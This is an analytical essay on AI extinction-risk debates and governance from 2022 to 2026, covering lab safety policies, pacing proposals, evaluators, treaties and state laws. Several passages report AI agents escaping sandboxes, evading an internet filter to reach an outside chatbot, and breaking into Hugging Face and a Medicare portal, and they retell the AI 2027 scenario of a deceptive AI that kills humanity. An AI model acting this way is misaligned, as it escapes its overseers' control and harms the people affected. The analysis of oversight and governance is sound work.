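On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a LessWrong post that MIRI had a new strategy, which he called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should therefore help humanity die with a little more dignity. The date and an April Fools' tag left readers unsure how seriously to take the announcement, but the reasoning was serious and supported continuing to work.

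He proposed to measure dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit. Raising the chance from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent is worth one unit, as is raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. When a situation is nearly hopeless, good work barely changes the probability but can still double the odds, so the scale lets people see that they have achieved something. Using it does not change which project is best, because any project that improves the odds more also improves the probability more.

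A small change in probability can also matter a great deal, so bad odds alone don't justify fatalism. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 0.5 to 1 per cent would save 40 million lives on average.

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, answered a few days later that people should "play to your outs" instead. The phrase comes from card games, where a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish accepted much of Yudkowsky's strategy and objected mainly to framing it as dying well, because people who think that way may stop looking for ways to win.

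Yudkowsky had already warned of the opposite danger, that people under pressure tend to make one convenient but unlikely assumption and then another. A plan that relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true, fits only one possible world in a thousand. Ladish's advice is better for motivation if people estimate their chances honestly, while Yudkowsky's protects better against wishful thinking. But Yudkowsky's slogan sounds like surrender to anyone who hasn't read the post.

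By its 2024 update, MIRI had come to see "a glimmer of hope" in the public's response to ChatGPT and in policymakers' interest. It still thought policy was very unlikely to save anyone, but more likely to than any other plan. It called giving up a mistake, and also warned against "piling on optimistic assumptions".

### Resignation and alarm in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people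 overnight.

Evan Hubinger, who had written the year before that alignment remained unsolved, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

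None of them said that catastrophe was almost certain. "Could" and "more than 10 per cent" are much weaker claims than 99.5 per cent, and Hubinger's figure is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive the decade. People mixed the estimates together as they repeated them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacked the claim that there was a 10 per cent chance of destruction by 2030, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

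Shendruk mainly objects that no data support such percentages and that they distract from what is really going on. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that giving a probability implies expertise. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, yet many people will take "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic as an expert's measurement. This is a good reason to treat the figure as one informed person's judgement, but not to replace it with zero, since people who think the risk is negligible have no record of such events to consult either.

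In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg asked why Coxon's message spread when so many similar warnings had not. Forlini, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), suggested that people were already anxious about data centres, jobs and OpenAI's agents, which had escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, thought that many people had privately held the view for some time. In his account, some had begun to admit it, and the resignation led many more to do so.

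### Whether the industry promotes the story

Axios reports that some critics think talk of extinction benefits the AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful, raises their valuations and invites regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. In the October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, finds Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation and holds the company responsible.

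The charge of marketing fits Coxon badly. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of recklessness in front of a very large audience. Axios' reporters also say they have spoken to dozens of people inside the labs who sounded more and more frightened in private.

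This evidence doesn't refute Ball's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. He objects to a debate in which the builders of a technology count as the only experts on its dangers. But "imposed by the industry" is poor history. Ball himself traces the warnings back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, and MIRI has worked on the alignment problem since about 2003. MIRI's record complicates both sides' accounts, since its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible and then changed their minds.

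### What the warnings asked people to do

Forlini complained that Coxon gave the public nothing to do. He proposed no legislation, named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, and offered no documents showing negligence. She thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change. She reported no measurements to support this prediction, but friends in a group chat, including an arts reporter, did ask her what to do about the apocalypse.

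*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Coxon called on other lab staff to rethink their work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this is hard to act on because researchers believe a less careful competitor will get ahead if they stop. Coxon decided that this reasoning was no longer good enough and left the industry. Hubinger accepted the same estimate of the risk but stayed, and each can say that he is acting on his belief.

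### Whether believers give up

Expecting catastrophe does not seem to have made its most committed believers stop trying. In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI 2025). MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), describes a daily news service, an article in *The Hill* calling for a global halt, and six new papers on governance. In it, MIRI asks readers to review a documentary about AI, join a march in San Francisco and contact their political representatives. After Coxon's resignation, MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

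Campaigners outside MIRI behave similarly. PauseAI, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, announced readings of the book in four countries to build support for a treaty. At its 2026 conference, members trained in lobbying, met politicians and protested. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes local organisers who repeatedly went back to the same representatives.

These people have given up on particular approaches but kept looking for others. Soares wrote in 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. They then spent two years looking for another plan before settling on public advocacy. The LessWrong thread *What would we do if alignment were futile?* drew proposals to persuade the heads of the labs and to tighten American export controls.

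This evidence comes from a self-selected group. People who found the forecast paralysing had no reason to join MIRI, and readers who decided nothing could be done didn't write newsletters about the book. Many of the visible believers also have colleagues who share their fears, and some have salaries that depend on continuing. Their conduct proves that a person can expect the worst and keep working for twenty years, but it doesn't show what proportion of people would. The 1,056 pledges on the march page give a small indication, since many more people had heard the argument, but they don't show whether the others despaired, disagreed or lived too far from Washington. Experiments on fear and on extinction messages can separate these explanations better, because the researchers choose who hears the warning.

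## The view that a careful AI company will keep us safe

After Coxon resigned, Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and kept working at Anthropic. People who make that choice usually defend it with an argument that dates from the company's founding. They say powerful AI is coming whether or not any one firm builds it, so the people leading its development should be those who worry about it most.

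### The case for building it carefully

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if nobody like Anthropic took part, either the world would lose the benefits, which he thinks include cures for most major diseases, or authoritarian governments would have the technology instead. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly, writing in their 2018 charter that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

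One careful company makes the world safer only if its care spreads to the others, a process Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and shares its analyses of risk so that society can oversee the industry better. Amodei also asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

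A company at the frontier can also study faults that weaker models don't have. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyber attack. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI applies the same idea to products, saying it cannot predict every problem from theory and has to learn by releasing systems step by step.

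The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own account of his recruits. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. Cost is a larger limit. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt from 1959, and they copied it because a belt is cheap and doesn't make a car slower. Rivals can copy a method for finding jailbreaks just as easily, but copying a six-month delay means losing six months of sales, and praise from recruits won't make up for that. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards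 a standard of safety that he considers woefully inadequate.

Other critics reject the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan treats the inevitability of superintelligence as a political claim. In his view, it hands authority over the future to the people who say they are building superintelligence, and it distracts from the harm that AI systems already do. His criticism of the logic has merit. Several companies in at least two countries can build powerful AI, so any one of them can correctly say that its own withdrawal would not stop the technology. But that doesn't mean nothing could stop them all, and each company that keeps building for this reason makes the argument more convincing to the others.

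### Who may wait

In the popular form of this story, most people have little to do. The public only has to choose a trustworthy product, legislators can leave a difficult subject to the people who understand it, and smaller labs can adopt whatever the leaders publish. The companies' own documents are less consistent. OpenAI says in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that guiding AI towards broad benefit is "our responsibility", but elsewhere it calls safety "a collective effort". Amodei also wants binding laws, so he gives legislators some of the responsibility.

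The story gives nearly all the work to a few thousand employees. They have to test the models, guard the weights, notice when something looks wrong and then hold a product back, although this loses their company money. An incident at OpenAI shows how hard this can be even for people who are trying. The Beijing News journalist 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, reports that on 20 September an agent in training, assigned to identify an article's author, found a gap in its internet filter and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes. The emergency plan required the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Somebody shut it down by hand two and a half hours later.

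OpenAI had set up these alarms after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anyone who trusts a careful company relies on its staff to know, even on a Sunday, who has the authority to stop a training run.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies have written down what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to PC Gamer, the original wording was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In a footnote, however, the company wrote that it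 might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this revision the most significant so far. Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. Time magazine reported in February that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.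 Under that rule a company in second place doesn't have to delay. If two companies each believe the other is ahead, both will carry on, and both could sincerely believe it because rivals keep their strongest models secret.

OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework. It said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

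The defence of such clauses is that restraint by one firm changes little. How much it changes depends on the risks the other firms run. If four labs each run an independent 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. If one lab eliminates its own risk, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 per cent, which is a large benefit from one company's decision. But if one of the other labs is reckless and runs a 50 per cent risk, a careful lab that eliminates its own risk lowers the total only from about 57 to about 55 per cent. The defence is therefore strongest when a rival is much more dangerous than oneself, and companies have an obvious motive for believing that about their rivals. These calculations also leave out what happens when a careful lab falls behind. Its customers and researchers may move to a less careful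 lab, so its restraint could do harm.

The objection is that every firm can wait for the others. Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Some had understood the old policy as a promise to stop regardless of what competitors did, and several say Anthropic employees had described it to them that way.

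This is the "free rider" excuse from Lamb and colleagues' list of climate arguments. It is more understandable in AI, because a company that slows down might let its competitors gain decisive power over it, while a country that burns less coal only loses some money. But an agreement among frontier labs would need only a handful of companies, whose chief executives already know one another. A climate agreement needs nearly two hundred governments, so the labs have less excuse for not having tried.

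How a company attaches the condition also matters. An exit clause, as in Anthropic's old footnote and OpenAI's framework, lets a company adopt a safeguard now and drop it later if rivals behave worse. An entry condition delays the safeguard until rivals agree to adopt it too. Exit clauses at least put some safeguards in place, though one reckless competitor can lead every company to drop them. Entry conditions protect a company from acting alone, but someone has to organize the agreement.

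### Slowing down together

By September 2026 the heads of both companies wanted that meeting. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival labs. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) summed up the company's position in the headline of their Axios report, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

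Amodei's September essay followed within days. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed "pacing the frontier", by which he meant that companies should go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe. The plan has three steps:

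1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only the step involving evaluators depended on Anthropic alone. The second step would require governments to act before companies or at the same time, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. The third step needs the US and Chinese governments. 罗 reports that Altman and Elon Musk both said Amodei was right, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the plan a step in the right direction. Their agreement required no action from them and did not include a promise to slow down.

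OpenAI has twice paused training on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. OpenAI paused again after an escape in September, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also covers. These pauses are the best evidence that a company can act without waiting for its rivals, but each followed an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI released a new flagship model in November.

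On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, a commitment they think every frontier lab should make. They did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. The proposal depends on labs acting together but does not require any particular lab to act first. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggests that Altman could do something about the problem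 himself.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a possible yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th token that actually comes next in a text of *N* tokens, its loss is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, as he acknowledges in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

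The scores are hard to compare because Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models each have a total loss of 3 on a word, one that splits it into two tokens scores 1.5 per token, and one that splits it into three scores 1. The second model looks better although it predicts the word equally well, so a naive limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner.

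Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve. He thought loss alone would make a poor limit, for three reasons reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model reads text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149 on a general measure of capability, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic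 has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Under his proposal, the labs would first have to agree on what to measure and publish comparable figures. His objections are sound, and he did publish data, but a dispute over what to measure also postpones deciding where to set the first limit.

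Anthropic took two more steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that this waiting period could get longer. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but legislators would have to act first.

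The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per model generation to slowing down to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei asks of legislators would add up to between 12 and 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that he hopes would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals overstate the delay, because the company can keep working with its older models during each wait. Even so, by Amodei's own estimate of the time needed, the voluntary waits are far too short and the legislated ones might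 be long enough.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that even a year or two would be enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. It wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

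### Inspectors inside the companies

An agreement to slow down depends on someone being able to check whether the companies keep it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in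 publication. The race to the top seems to have worked here, since a rival adopted the practice within two months. Amodei's call for governments to require the practice and a White House accord that favoured it may also have helped.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result of this access, assesses how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up progress would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

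Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor these measures too.

The political communication scholar David Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but thinks Amodei has chosen the wrong remedy. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to rein in its own excesses, and observes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's public offering despite his worries. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's, saying that too much safety work remained. Karpf's main objection is to the comparison with banking, because banks pay attention to their on-site supervisors knowing that the government can impose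 serious penalties, whereas METR can only publish its findings, with redactions, or leave.

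## The view that governments will step in

Karpf complained that no government backs embedded evaluators by punishing companies that ignore them. Many people assume that one eventually will. Some expect the state to take over AI development, some expect states to sign a treaty, and others think politicians will act only after an accident frightens them. In each case, officials do the hard work and most other people can wait for them to start.

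### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, the best-known argument that the US government will end up building superintelligence itself. Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast superintelligence by the end of the decade. He expected national security officials to take charge and absorb the frontier labs by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he called "The Project".

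Aschenbrenner reasoned that if superintelligence can decide the outcome of wars, no government will leave it to a start-up. He argued that only a state can protect it from another state's spies, and he wanted the labs guarded as closely as the B-21 bomber. He also preferred to have officials who answer to voters and courts decide how to use it. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his confidence that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". It also notes that he called himself "a big believer in the American private sector" three pages before proposing a vast nationalisation.

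His best argument is about safety. Companies in a close race would fall behind if they stopped when they found a fault. A government project a year ahead of its nearest rival could spend six months on alignment and still be in the lead.

The argument from security has a practical weakness. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, notes that most AI chips are manufactured and packaged in Taiwan. A project that used today's supply chains could install Chinese "trojan horses" in its own data centres, and moving those supply chains to America would take years.

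State ownership also leaves open what the state would do with the technology. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for nationalisation from the left. He wants to expropriate the companies because they are dangerous and are embedding themselves in the security state, the part of government that Aschenbrenner would put in charge.

### A treaty or a ban

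In the treaty story, no country has to trust a national project because either no country builds superintelligence or all of them build it slowly under inspection. MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest version. Soares defended the idea in a podcast with the Carnegie Endowment, urging the US, China and other countries to join together to stop superintelligence (Bateman and Soares, *Will AI Kill Us All?*, 2025).

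A milder plan appeared in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China, as part of a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", said Larsen, one of its backers. The extra time would let governments work out policy and prepare for job losses, and let researchers work on alignment.

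The best argument for a treaty is that a country that slows down alone may lose its position, while countries that slow down together keep theirs and face less danger. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous number of chips, which are easier to find than a secret laboratory. But a treaty doesn't require any country to slow down until enough have signed, so a government can support one and keep racing in the meantime without contradicting itself.

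### Waiting for a warning shot

A warning shot is a serious but survivable AI incident that people expect to prompt action. The best argument for expecting one to work is historical. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and in January 1914 governments signed the first international convention on safety at sea. Safety rules cost money, and they have few champions until a disaster makes voters pay attention and shows everyone what went wrong.

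The story that governments will step in lets even legislators wait, and it depends on an accident that people notice, survive and can trace to a cause. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) doubts that AI will cause such an accident. Liability law requires identifying someone whose action caused harm, but thousands of interacting agents may cause harm that nobody can trace to a single decision. Fortunato expects people to lose control gradually, by giving agents one more tool each time the agents do well. If so, there may be no single event alarming enough to make a legislature act.

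### Two endings, two votes apart

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) combines all three stories in one detailed scenario. The team, which included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It said it was trying to predict events, not recommend them.

In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain leads the race and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain's alignment researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders call for a pause, and the White House places officials alongside OpenBrain's managers on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4. The story has a separate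 ending for each decision.

| | Race ending: 6–4 to continue | Slowdown ending: 6–4 to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee | Accepts quick fixes, then gives Agent-4's successor more and more autonomy | Restricts Agent-4, shuts it down once researchers prove it lied, and ends up controlling superintelligence |
| President | Lets the race continue when China offers a pause | Uses the Defense Production Act to close five rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
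| Safety researchers | Lose the argument and write memos that managers ignore | Gain several dozen outside experts, then hundreds, and build a model whose reasoning they can read |
| Congress | Has no further part in the decision | Passes a few payments for displaced workers |
| Public | Mostly supports talks with China, then enjoys a boom | Mostly wants AI stopped, and later welcomes a treaty |
| China | Offers large concessions in return for a pause | Fails to get a mutual slowdown, then signs a treaty that the two countries' AIs designed |
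| Outcome | The AI kills humanity in 2030 | People survive, and a small committee holds enormous power |

The two endings differ by the votes of two committee members. The leak, the subpoenas and the public anger all come before the vote, so they happen in both endings. In one of them, humanity goes extinct even though the warning shot worked perfectly, with proof in the newspapers and a furious public. The public can affect the result only by frightening two more members of a committee it didn't choose.

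The race ending also bears on Aschenbrenner's argument about safety, because a lead makes the world safer only if whoever holds it is willing to give some of it up. DeepCent falls three months behind, which gives OpenBrain more time for alignment. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

The treaty does badly even in the slowdown ending. In December 2027 diplomats consider a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. They have a workable way to check compliance, in which each country would register its advanced chips and let the other fit monitoring devices to them. Cheating would gain little, because a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. But neither government wants to appear to give in, so they do nothing. A treaty follows in July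 2028, after the two countries' AIs have secretly negotiated the real terms.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. The slowdown ending is the hopeful one, yet no legislature makes any of the important decisions in it. When the opposition candidate in the 2028 election demands that Congress control the AI, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow.

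A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, drops the assumption that OpenBrain has a large lead, which looked doubtful by early 2026. Two American rivals are only a month behind it, so a committee that stops one company no longer stops the race. The July 2026 plan fits that situation better because it slows several companies at once.

### What Washington did in 2026

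In June, a federal executive order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a sharp change of direction. The framework is voluntary, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

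On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump said he would name about ten people to oversee the enterprise, and called the accord "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

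On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

External audits and board oversight are sensible, and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". They gave no date, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Two weeks earlier, *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) had argued that letting AI companies decide how to govern themselves was a more immediate danger than extinction. Amodei, who signed, said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

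Aschenbrenner's predicted date for a national project has not passed, but so far the government is asking the companies to supervise themselves, which is nearly the opposite of absorbing them into one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticizes the bill, which it says would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

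### The states went further

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with revenue above $500 million a year, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In July, the governor of Illinois signed a law that will require annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to do so.

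Auditors may do much the same work under the White House accord and the Illinois law, but companies can't stop hiring them under the Illinois law. Still, a million-dollar fine is trivial to a company with billions in revenue. The laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and companies can still decide how fast to develop AI.

The president has also tried to limit what states can do. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's AI website, lists a December 2025 order against state laws that the administration thinks obstruct national policy. Because American governments disagree with each other, a prediction that "government" will step in needs to specify which one.

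### How fast the warning shots worked

At least two incidents that year were of the kind the warning-shot story predicts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that lets developers share AI models. Hugging Face told the BBC, in a passage quoted in *Kill switch*, that an AI had done this "at superhuman speed" with little or no human guidance. Fortunato describes how about 1,200 agents in cybersecurity tests had exchanged tens of thousands of messages through shared infrastructure and built on one another's discoveries.

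In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI reacted within weeks by pausing its frontier training in August. The White House accord came between two and three months after the Hugging Face breach. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it includes protections against AI systems gaining unintended access. The breach therefore probably influenced it. But Coxon's resignation had alarmed the public three weeks before the signing, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting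 as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. It is not possible to tell how much each event influenced the accord.

Legislators were slower. Australia was still planning its response in November, about two months after learning of the breach. The only binding rules were state laws drafted before any accident prompted them. California's was in force before either incident, and Illinois's governor signed that state's bill too soon after the Hugging Face breach for the breach to explain it.

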